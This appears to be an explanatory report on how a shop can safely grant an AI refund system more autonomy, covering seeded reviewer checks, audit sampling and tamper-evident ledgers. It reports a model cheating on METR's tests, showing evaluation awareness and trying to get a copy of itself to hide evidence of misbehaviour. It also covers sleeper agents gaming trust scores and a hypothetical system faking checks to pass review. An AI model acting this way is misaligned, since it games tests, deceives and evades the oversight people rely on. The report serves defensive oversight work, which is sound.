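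*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what communities can do when anyone can change identity. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment from established members. Honest newcomers get this treatment too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have changed their names. The paper proves that, in a large population of players who meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation.

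Full review at the start is similar to these dues, except that the shop pays for the reviews and a fresh start costs the vendor nothing. If the contract charged the vendor for these reviews, renaming the product would be less attractive. The shop could also tie the record to the vendor and the underlying model as well as the product name, and require the vendor to disclose earlier versions.

The reverse trick is to keep a trusted name but quietly replace the model with a cheaper one, so the shop doesn't know the old approval record no longer applies.

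### Deciding what counts as success

Whoever chooses the scoring rule can change a record without changing any of the work. For example, in June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

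The model often cheated, by METR's definition, which covers exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

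| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

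The shop could face the same choice. Suppose 85 of 100 drafts are right and five are wrong. In the other ten, the system marked an item as returned, without checking, so that the draft would pass the reviewer's checklist. The success rate is 85% if those ten count as failures, 94% if the shop leaves them out, and 95% if they count as successes. Only the last rule meets the shop's old 95% threshold, and a vendor would prefer that rule. The shop should therefore decide how to treat such cases before anyone knows the result. Treating them as failures seems right, since some of the ten items may never have come back.

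OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A customer that lets its vendor calculate the approval rate has less protection than this arrangement provided, unless it can check the underlying decisions itself.

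### Systems that notice the review

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported a rise in evaluation awareness. METR likewise observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. This observation doesn't include a rate, so we can't tell from it whether awareness has continued to rise.

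A model's awareness that it is being reviewed does no harm if it behaves the same way without review. But an approval record can't distinguish such a model from one that behaves well only under review. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its refund system behaves well only under review. Such a system would be as likely as a reliable one to produce clean drafts while reviewed, so the shop has no reason to lower its estimate after 239 clean drafts, or even after 24,000.

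Checks that the system can't recognise are much better evidence. A system that gets 5% of refunds wrong when it believes nobody is looking has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 such checks without a mistake. But promotion can reveal that review has stopped. For example, the shop's system can only write drafts at the lower trust level, but has a tool that sends money at the higher one. The shop could hide this difference by giving the system the same tool at both levels and letting separate software decide whether to hold a payment for review. The system might still find other clues, such as how long payments take.

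Current evidence doesn't establish that systems in ordinary use do worse work once review stops. METR's observations come from tests. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents happened outside formal tests, but they were discovered through monitoring and provide no comparison between reviewed and unreviewed work.

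METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less visibly, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. A shop that marked down every draft in which the system admitted doubt could create this pressure on a small scale, and the system would stop admitting doubt but might keep making mistakes.

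### A defence that punishes bad conduct more

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for groups of cooperating agents in which one is a sleeper agent, meaning it behaves well and builds up trust until a trigger sets off its harmful behaviour. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If an instruction looks doubtful, several trusted agents vote on whether to block it, and votes from confident agents with high trust scores count for more.

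DynaTrust then updates the sender's own score, which is α / (α + β). A safe instruction adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The weight ω is larger for critical tasks, and the penalty Ψ is much larger than 1, so trust falls faster than it rises. If the score drops below about 0.3, the software isolates the agent and replaces it with a clean copy.

Suppose safe instructions have a weight (ω) of 1, unsafe ones have a weight (Ψ) of 10, and an agent has sent 50 safe instructions and no unsafe ones. One unsafe instruction lowers its trust from 100% to 83%, and it then needs 140 safe ones to get back to 95%. That is a strong penalty for a single lapse, but a longer safe record weakens it. It takes 12 unsafe instructions in a row to bring trust below 30% after 50 safe ones, and 117 after 500. An attacker can therefore send more unsafe instructions before losing trust by first building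 a longer safe record.

The forgetting factor that Nipu and colleagues use would limit this. With the same penalty and a factor of 0.95, five failures in a row would be enough, no matter how long the agent had behaved well. But old failures fade too, which helps an attacker who can wait.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks mixed with attacks, using four systems for coordinating agents and five language models. They compared it with no defence and with a zero-tolerance rule that isolates an agent after a single failure:

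| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not applicable | 85.4% |
| Zero tolerance | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust blocked 85% to 99%, depending on the combination of software and model. It still blocked 75% to 88% without its changing trust scores, so much of its protection came from inspecting each instruction. This matters for graduated autonomy because DynaTrust never stops screening, while the shop promotes its system to review less.

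The simulated attackers also acted on preset triggers and didn't adjust their behaviour to keep their scores above the limit. Even so, in a trial of 100 turns with 20 attacks, DynaTrust didn't isolate the attacker until turn 69, though its checks could still block individual instructions before then. The agent that replaced it reached a trust score of about 0.95 almost immediately. That is sensible if the fault lay in the old agent's memory, which the replacement doesn't inherit, but if it lay in the language model, the same faulty model would regain high trust under a new name. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a group of malicious agents could vote for one another.

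Nipu and colleagues object that a single trust score misses an agent that is cooperative but unreliable. They keep separate scores and let a low score for something basic, such as accuracy, lower the scores that depend on it. If the shop's system scored 98% for conduct but only 40% for accuracy, full dependence would reduce its conduct score to about 39%. They assume that an informative check exists for each score. The shop would have to check whether refunds are right, because a system that has learned to look right would score well on approvals too.

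## How are reviewers and promoted systems checked?

The ledger doesn't show how many wrong refunds the reviewers approved before a promotion. It also doesn't show how many the system paid afterward, because nobody looked at most of those refunds. The shop needs both numbers, and it can estimate the first by testing its reviewers with planted mistakes and the second by checking some of the refunds the system has already paid.

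### Planting mistakes for reviewers

Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks but give no procedure. The shop could run one like this:

1. An employee outside the review team copies an old refund with a confirmed answer and adds a mistake, such as $200 in place of $20. She stores the right answer where reviewers can't see it.
2. She gives the copy a new claim number, adds that number to a block list in the payment software, and makes the refund payable to an account the shop owns.
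3. The software puts the draft in the review queue at a random time.
4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects it.
5. If she approves it, the payment software blocks the payment and sends nothing to any customer. The reviewer then learns what she missed.
6. The result goes into a separate record, so that planted mistakes don't lower the system's approval rate.

If the block fails, the money only moves from one of the shop's accounts to another.

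A reviewer might correct the greeting and leave the wrong refund amount. The shop would count the draft as caught because she edited it, but the wrong refund would still go out. The shop should therefore record whether each edit fixed the planted mistake. It should also plant some correct drafts to find out how often reviewers make needless changes.

### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. The shop would also need to check each altered draft again in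 its original form if it used live drafts instead of copies of old ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. After allowing for the type of item and the difficulty of the test, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

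Screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the fake threats shown by threat image projection (TIP). TIP scores help identify the better screeners but overstate how many real threats they would find. Earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues was less encouraging, with a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and no correlation in another.

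It is less clear whether TIP improves detection. In theory it should, because it makes threats less rare. Screeners' scores at this airport rose over the four years, but the study had no comparison group working without TIP, so the rise could have come from experience, training, better recruitment or seeing the same images repeatedly.

If planted mistakes do keep reviewers alert, the reviewers' catch rate may fall below the measured one once the shop stops planting them. Suppose 1% of the shop's drafts are wrong and it plants mistakes at the airport's rate of 2.9%. Reviewers then see mistakes in nearly 4% of drafts during the checks, but in only about 1% afterward.

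Judging individual reviewers takes many more checks than judging a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. By the last half-year, it took 189 images, because most screeners scored so well that they were hard to tell apart. Decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. A shop employee who reviews 160 drafts a day would need seven to 14 working weeks to see that many planted mistakes at the airport's rate.

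### Correcting the record

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted mistakes, a catch rate of 70%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 83%. With four times as many planted mistakes and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

The shop can use the catch rate to estimate the error rate from the correction rate, r. Reviewers correct a share ed of all drafts because the drafts are wrong, and a share (1 − e)f needlessly, so r = ed + (1 − e)f. Solving for the error rate gives:

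e = (r − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. The tired reviewers at the shop corrected 3.45% of drafts. If seeded checks show that they catch 30% of wrong drafts and needlessly correct 0.5% of good ones, the error rate is 2.95 / 29.5, or 10%. The fresh reviewers corrected 10.8% of drafts. They catch 90% of wrong drafts and needlessly correct 2% of good ones, so the formula again gives 10%.

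The estimated error rate is only as accurate as the estimate of d. If the 30% came from 12 catches in 40 checks, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%, and the error rate from about 6% to 18%. With 120 catches in 400 checks, the error rate would range from about 9% to 12%. Chance variation in r and f would widen both error-rate ranges.

For a good system, f can matter more than d. Suppose 1.25% of drafts are wrong, which is exactly the shop's bar, and reviewers catch 80% of those (d) and needlessly correct 0.5% of the rest (f). They correct about 1.49% of all drafts. If the shop wrongly believes that f is 1%, it will estimate an error rate of about 0.6% and conclude that the system is well within the bar. This is another reason to plant correct drafts as well as wrong ones.

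### Making planted mistakes realistic

Planted mistakes that are too easy to spot make the system look better than it is. If the tired reviewers caught 70% of the planted mistakes but only 30% of the real ones, the formula would give an error rate of 4.2% instead of 10%.

Airports have this problem because their threat image projection (TIP) software places the false threats automatically. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched images from an airport's TIP system. In about one image in six, the threat was oddly aligned with the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The overall effect was small. Without the odd alignment, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%.

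Simple bags distorted the results much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of bags with little clutter and few opaque areas, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. They note that a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. In the shop, a $20 refund changed to $2,000 is easy to spot, like a gun in an uncluttered bag, but a refund for the right amount and the wrong item is harder to notice.

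The shop should also be careful about where it gets its examples. Mistakes that reviewers caught are probably easier to catch than average, while those that surfaced through complaints are the ones reviewers missed. A thorough check of randomly chosen drafts, including approved ones, would give a fairer collection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. The shop would also have to replace its examples regularly, starting with the ones that everybody catches.

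### Signs of careless review

Singapore's guidance suggests some cheaper checks on reviewers. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of the framework on 22 January, on behalf of the country's digital ministry. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a version with more advice on guarding against automation bias. It recommends regular audits of human oversight, which can include:

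- the override rate, meaning how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping
- response times, since quick decisions may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue
- reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's.

The shop already stores most of this information, but none of it can replace a seeded check. The override rate is the shop's correction rate, which also falls when the system improves. Response times are more useful when the shop knows what a proper review involves. Someone who approves a damage claim in four seconds can't have looked at the photographs and the order history, but an employee who decides quickly on simple double charges may just be good at the job. A careless reviewer also won't stand out if the whole team has stopped reading the drafts.

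These signs are therefore most useful for deciding whom to test. IMDA also recommends teaching reviewers about common agent failures, such as following an outdated policy. The shop could plant mistakes like these to check whether the training worked.

### Sampling refunds after promotion

Once the system pays refunds by itself, reviewers don't decide on most of them, so the shop can no longer use the catch rate to correct its figures. The shop needs to audit a sample of refunds instead. If every refund is equally likely to be selected and the auditor judges each one correctly, the share of wrong refunds in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

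Checking only suspicious refunds gives the wrong error rate. Suppose 20 of a shop's 1,000 refunds are wrong, a rate of 2%, and monitoring software flags 50 as unusual, including ten of the wrong ones. The error rate among flagged refunds is 20%. Dividing the ten mistakes found by all 1,000 refunds gives 1%. To estimate the true rate, the shop could check all 50 flagged refunds and a random tenth of the other 950. It would find one mistake in that tenth on average. Multiplying that by ten and adding the ten mistakes among the flagged refunds gives an estimated total of 20.

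The same method lets the shop check costly refunds more often. Suppose that over ten days the system pays 9,800 ordinary refunds and 200 large ones. The shop audits 5% of the ordinary refunds and half of the large ones, then weights each mistake by the number of refunds that each audited one represents:

| Type of refund | Paid | Audited | Wrong in the audit | Weight | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
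| Ordinary | 9,800 | 490 | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Large | 200 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The estimated error rate is 148 out of 10,000, or about 1.5%. Without the weights, it would be 11 out of 590, or 1.9%, because the sample overrepresents large refunds. If a wrong ordinary refund costs $200 and a wrong large one costs $5,000, the eight large mistakes cost $40,000 and the 140 ordinary ones $28,000. An equal-chance sample of the same size would have included only about 12 large refunds and might easily have missed the mistakes on them, which cost more in total.

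Seven mistakes in 490 ordinary refunds are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%, so the shop can't tell from this audit whether those refunds meet the 1.25% bar. To find out, the shop would need to pool several audits, as long as the system hadn't changed between them.

Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's guidance, already audits work that its AI agent does without review. The agent resolves about 60% of the company's own IT support requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these biweekly. Dayos chose which tasks the agent could handle alone by judging how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic, rather than by the agent's approval record. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but doesn't say how many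 requests the reviewer checks or how many mistakes the checks have found.

### Blind second review

An auditor who sees the system's draft first may be too ready to agree with it. In a blind second review, the auditor works out the right refund from the customer's claim, the photographs and the order history before seeing what the system paid. She also doesn't know whether anyone has approved or flagged the system's refund. A blind review takes longer than an ordinary one. If each blind review costs $6, auditing 59 refunds a day costs $354, compared with $2,000 for ordinary review of all 1,000.

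Before a promotion, blind review can also measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. The tired reviewers approved about 966 of 1,000 drafts, including 70 that were wrong. If an auditor re-examined a random sample of 200 approved drafts, she would find about 14 mistakes. These are real mistakes, so their realism isn't in doubt, as it can be with planted ones.

Blind review requires a lot of reading when mistakes are rare. If 1% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, only about 0.3% of approved drafts contain a mistake. An auditor would have to read about 4,000 approved drafts to find 12 misses, whereas reviewers would miss 12 of 40 planted mistakes on average. The shop could use planted mistakes for regular measurement and an occasional blind review to check whether those mistakes are too easy to catch.

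### Complaints and reversals

The shop also learns of some mistakes later, from complaints, reversed payments and parcels that turn up. An audit can show what share of all mistakes is discovered this way.

Suppose the shop audits refunds that are at least a month old and finds 20 underpayments and 20 overpayments. Customers had complained about 15 of the underpayments but only one of the overpayments. Customers therefore report about three-quarters of underpayments, so 30 such complaints in a later month would suggest about 40 underpayments. They report very few overpayments, so the shop will have to keep looking for those itself. The audit waits a month because if the auditor fixed a mistake the next day, the shop would never learn whether the customer would have complained.

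### Seeded tests of the system

The shop can plant test cases for the system as well as for its reviewers. AWS describes synthetic "honeypot" cases with known correct behaviour, which its software would add to a small share of an agent's normal traffic. The software checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided any forbidden ones. It does not check the agent's wording, which can vary even when the behaviour is right. The results stay out of the agent's production metrics. AWS reports no results from field use.

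Honeypots are especially useful for rare dangers. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from a thief who has taken over a customer's account. At 1,000 requests a day, an audit of 5.9% of refunds would include one of these about every 17 days. The shop could instead write ten fake requests of this kind today, direct any payments to its own account, and see how the system responds.

Honeypots only test cases that somebody thought of, so their pass rate doesn't give the error rate on customers' requests. If the system passes 50 honeypots about stolen accounts and then misreads a new type of warranty, only an audit of real work is likely to reveal the mistake. Checking that the system used its tools in the right sequence also misses some wrong decisions. The shop's system could look up the order, read the policy and then issue a refund, but pay $200 instead of $20, so the shop should also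 check the amount and the payee.

### AI models as auditors

An AI model could check every refund for much less than $2 each. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but still recommends some human review. However, an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if both use the same model.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong. In 30 of those, the system misread a photograph, and the auditor misreads it in the same way. The auditor catches 18 of the other 20, so it catches 36% of all the mistakes. If the shop tests the auditor only on mistakes that employees invented, the auditor may catch 90% of them. The shop would then divide the 1.8% of refunds that the auditor rejected by 0.9 and estimate an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 5%.

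Asking the model several times is unlikely to help if it consistently misreads a photograph, because all its answers will probably be wrong. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8% only if the errors were independent. A model from another company may make different mistakes, though the shop would have to test that. The most direct test is a blind human review of a random sample of refunds that the AI auditor accepted.

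AI auditors can also rely too much on confident language. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI judges made this mistake when trying to recognise agents' false claims of success. None of the judges scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Their own design gives AI models a smaller role. It re-examines an agent's recorded test results, both passes and failures. Software reruns the test's grading program, traces where the agent's answers came from, compares the agent's claim of success with the new result, and repeats the task five times. AI models help label the evidence by majority vote, but every decision follows fixed rules.

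Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on one set of professional tasks survived all four checks, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on a second set. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because a pass also fails if the software can't rerun the grading program or if repeated attempts give different results. Sediqin and colleagues found that fixed checks alone rejected most of the passes that failed. These were tests, not work for customers, but the division of labour would suit the shop. A model could read a complaint and identify the item that the customer says is broken, and ordinary software could then check whether the item was in the order and how much it cost.

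### Who should audit

The auditor shouldn't belong to the review team or work for the vendor, because both have an interest in the result. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a quality-control team set the rules for covert tests. The airport recruited people to carry the prohibited items, and the team later used the X-ray images to judge how hard each test had been. At the shop, someone in finance could write the planted mistakes, and software could pick the audit sample at random. The finance employee would need enough training to judge a damage claim.

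How the shop uses the results affects how people review. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. If the shop punished reviewers for missing planted mistakes but not for needless corrections, their safest course would be to reject anything doubtful, and more customers would wait for refunds they were owed. Buser and colleagues couldn't check for this overcaution because the TIP system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke ordinary rules, such as the limit on liquids. The shop can measure overcaution by scoring reviewers on planted correct drafts too.

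Auditors also miss mistakes, so the shop should plant a few known ones in the audit sample. If its auditor catches 90% of them and never objects to a correct refund, the 1.5% error rate from the ten-day audit should be adjusted to about 1.6%.

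## How is the ledger of approvals kept trustworthy?

The shop's approval rates, audit results and promotions all depend on the ledger, so someone who can change it can get the system promoted without improving its drafts. The shop should therefore keep the ledger in a form that lets an outsider work out the system's trust level from the entries alone and notice if anyone has altered them.

### What one entry holds

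Suppose the reviewer edits the refund for the cracked coffee grinder because the policy covers only the lid. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,812; 3 March, 10:42 |
| Task type | Refund for damaged goods |
| Proposed action | Refund $80 to the customer's card |
| What the reviewer saw | Complaint, one photograph, order history, returns policy of 1 February |
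| Reviewer | Employee 17 |
| Decision | Edited from $80 to $12; only the lid is covered |
| Versions | Model 5.2, prompt 31, payment tool 8 |
| Rule in force | Rule 4: promote if reviewers approve at least 95 of the last 100 drafts of this type unchanged |
| Result | 90 of the last 100; the system stays at the lower trust level |

An outsider can count the last 100 decisions, apply rule 4 and compare the answer with the result in the entry. The version numbers show which decisions concern the current system. The list of what the reviewer saw matters because an approval means less if the photograph never loaded. Storing the rule with each entry stops the shop from lowering the standard later and claiming it was always that low. Sato similarly requires operators to log any change to how quickly old scores decay, since an operator could otherwise inflate an agent's scores by slowing the decay.

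In the individual Internet-Draft *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, Zagarella (2026) suggests recording the assessed risk of each action, the oversight it required, and whether the check came before the action. Without that last field, someone could review a refund after payment and make it look as though they had reviewed it first. Zagarella also proposes an optional field for the autonomy level in force at the time.

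Each change of trust level needs its own entry. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, has a record type for these changes. Each record lists the old permissions, the new ones, the event that caused the change and who was responsible. Reading these records in order shows what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

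The shop should also record whether each refund went through. In the 45 coding sessions behind *Soei*, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file failed or received no confirmation. A log written when the agent made each request would have counted all 40 as edits. The shop can avoid this by adding a second entry when the payment company confirms a refund.

### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good function any change to the data almost certainly produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash also depends on all earlier entries.

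Here is a chain small enough to check by hand. Each entry's number is ten times the refund in dollars, plus 1 if the reviewer approved it, 2 if she edited it or 3 if she rejected it. The entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's number and dividing by 997. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. For the second entry below, 31 × 201 + 2,003 is 8,234, which leaves a remainder of 258.

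Now suppose someone changes the second entry from rejected to approved, so that its number becomes 2,001:

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $20, approved | 201 | 201 | 201 |
| 2. $200, rejected | 2,003 | 258 | 256 |
| 3. $35, approved | 351 | 373 | 311 |

If the forger leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the second one gets 256 instead of 258. If the forger replaces 258 with 256, the third hash no longer matches.

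This toy function is easy to cheat. A forger could replace the rejected $200 refund with an approved $599 refund without changing any hash. Real ledgers use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

The *Soei* prototype uses SHA-256 in this way. Its developers changed one field in the middle of a ledger of 42,398 events, and the software detected the change. Checking the whole chain took about a third of a second on a laptop. At that speed, the shop could check a year of refunds, or 365,000 entries, in about three seconds.

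### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

A forger who controls the whole ledger can change the second entry and then recalculate every later hash. The new chain ends in 311 and has no internal errors. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 373, can tell that it is a forgery.

The shop should therefore publish checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the latest hash, the number of entries and the date, with a digital signature that shows who issued it. The shop could send one to its accountants every evening. An employee could still alter that day's entries before the checkpoint went out, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering.

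With a simple chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from a refund's entry to the checkpoint to confirm that the refund is in the published record. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. For four entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results to produce a single value, the root, which goes into the checkpoint.

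To prove that the second entry is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor that entry, the hash of the first entry, and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The auditor calculates the root and compares it with the checkpoint, without seeing the other three refunds. For a year's 365,000 entries, a proof contains at most 19 hashes. A similar short proof can show that a later tree contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

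### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

Web browsers have relied on Merkle trees for years. A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public, append-only logs. Major browsers now expect a new certificate to come with signed proof that it has been submitted to these logs.

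The logs let a website's owner look for certificates in its name that it never requested, but they don't establish that a certificate is genuine. The shop's ledger is private, so customers can't check it for false refunds in the same way. An auditor or someone in finance has to check it for them.

An outside witness can make it harder to rewrite a log or show different versions to different people. The witness keeps the last checkpoint it accepted. When the shop presents a new one, the witness uses a short proof to confirm that the new log extends the old one, then signs the new checkpoint. It receives only hashes, which reveal nothing about individual refunds.

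A single witness could be dishonest or lose control of its key, so the shop could appoint three and require two of them to sign every checkpoint. If the shop then tried to get two conflicting checkpoints approved, at least one witness would have to sign both.

### False, missing and conflicting entries

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. If the refund system writes its own log, it can send $80 and record $12, and the chain will preserve the wrong figure. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore separate the record store from the agent and have each outside service record the request it received. The payment company's record of $80 would then expose the false entry. Neither record can show whether the lid was cracked, so audits of the refunds themselves have to check that.

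Version numbers can be wrong too, for example if a vendor replaces the model without saying so. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest attestation, which is signed evidence of which software produced a record. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the shop needs the vendor's cooperation to get this evidence.

Someone could also leave an entry out before the software adds it to the chain. Suppose reviewers approve 94 of 100 drafts unchanged, edit two and reject four. The approval rate is 94%, just below the shop's old 95% bar. Leaving out the four rejections raises the rate to 94 out of 96, or about 98%.

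To reveal this, the shop needs to compare the ledger with something that exists before the decision. Payments wouldn't work, because a rejected draft doesn't lead to one. The shop's email software could number every complaint on arrival, so the four missing decisions would show up as gaps in the ledger. The numbers have to come from outside the review software, since a person who can skip an entry there may also be able to renumber the rest. Payment records are still useful for finding refunds that the system paid without an entry.

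A vendor could also keep two ledgers, showing the shop one that includes the four rejections and an auditor one that omits them. Each would pass an integrity check. The shop and the auditor can detect this by comparing checkpoints or requiring signatures from the same witnesses. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering important records with several independent logs and comparing them. They acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the record keepers.

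The shop also needs a rule for failed checks. Zagarella would treat every result in a damaged chain as a failure. Tampering then couldn't help a system get promoted, but a faulty disk or a hostile employee could get a good system demoted. The shop would then have to pay for full review until someone restored the ledger from a backup.

### The record in Progressive Trust

In the first version of his Progressive Trust draft, Sato bases an agent's scores entirely on an append-only record of events. Control software outside the agent signs each event. After a restart, the software must be able to rebuild all of an agent's scores from this record alone. If an outside analyst calculates the scores, the control software must check them against the record before accepting them.

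Sato adds three kinds of event for changes in trust:

- When a score changes, the event gives the size of the change and its cause, such as a finished session or decay.
- When the software recommends more or less authority, the event includes a full copy of the agent's scores at that moment.
- When a recommendation takes effect, the event gives the new ceiling and identifies who applied it.

A manager who approves a recommendation for promotion must also sign it. An investigator could later see which scores she was shown and confirm that she approved that particular change.

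Each of these three kinds of event refers to the previous event by an identifier, not by its hash. Sato defines the underlying record in a companion draft. If nothing else tied the events together, whoever held the control software's signing key could rewrite an old event and sign it again. An outside checkpoint would reveal the change.

### Standards for agent logs

There is no agreed format for such records yet. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a May request for a meeting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that existing logs capture separate parts of an agent's work. They have no common way to connect what a user wanted with the permissions an agent had, the other agents it used and what it did. The proposed working group would define shared record formats and ways to pass identifying information between services, but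 it would not decide what organisations have to audit.

The meeting took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda lists it as an exploratory session, not a working group meeting, with half an hour set aside to discuss the scope and the draft charter. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the challenge of identifying AI agents came up repeatedly at the conference. She adds that much of the discussion was about old problems, such as delegation and accountability, which AI agents make faster and larger.

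The designs by Sato, by Zagarella, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are all individual drafts. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which defines a package of records for outside inspectors, is also an individual draft. A company that adopts one of these formats now may have to convert its records later.

The United States has no settled requirements either. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing who delegated their tasks. It received about 650 responses to a paper on the subject. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May also asked for common incident formats and better preservation of evidence.

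### Who may write, correct and read

The shop can limit what each person or program is able to do with the ledger:

| Who | May add | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Refund system | Nothing directly; separate software records its drafts | Past cases that the shop selects |
| Reviewer | Decisions, under her own login | Cases assigned to her |
| Manager | Signed changes of trust level | Decisions and rates |
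| Auditor | Findings and corrections | Everything, including seeded checks |
| Vendor | Nothing | Results for its own product, without customers' details |

Nobody in the table may edit or delete an entry. Reviewers also can't see which cases are seeded checks.

An authorised person corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. If a parcel refunded as lost arrives a week later, the auditor adds "entry 4,650: approved, but the parcel arrived on 10 March". The original decision stays in the ledger, so the shop can also check whether the manager followed the rule, given what she knew on the day of the promotion.

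People can also use corrections to improve a record unfairly. Sato recommends letting people mark a reversed action as the result of outside events, such as bad weather, so that it doesn't count against the agent. Someone who wants a promotion could overuse this exemption. Each use should therefore have its own entry, with a name and a reason, and the auditor should check a sample of these entries.

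### Deletion from a permanent record

The ledger contains personal data about customers and the employees who review their refunds. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. That right is hard to honor in an append-only ledger, because removing a customer's complaint would break the hash chain.

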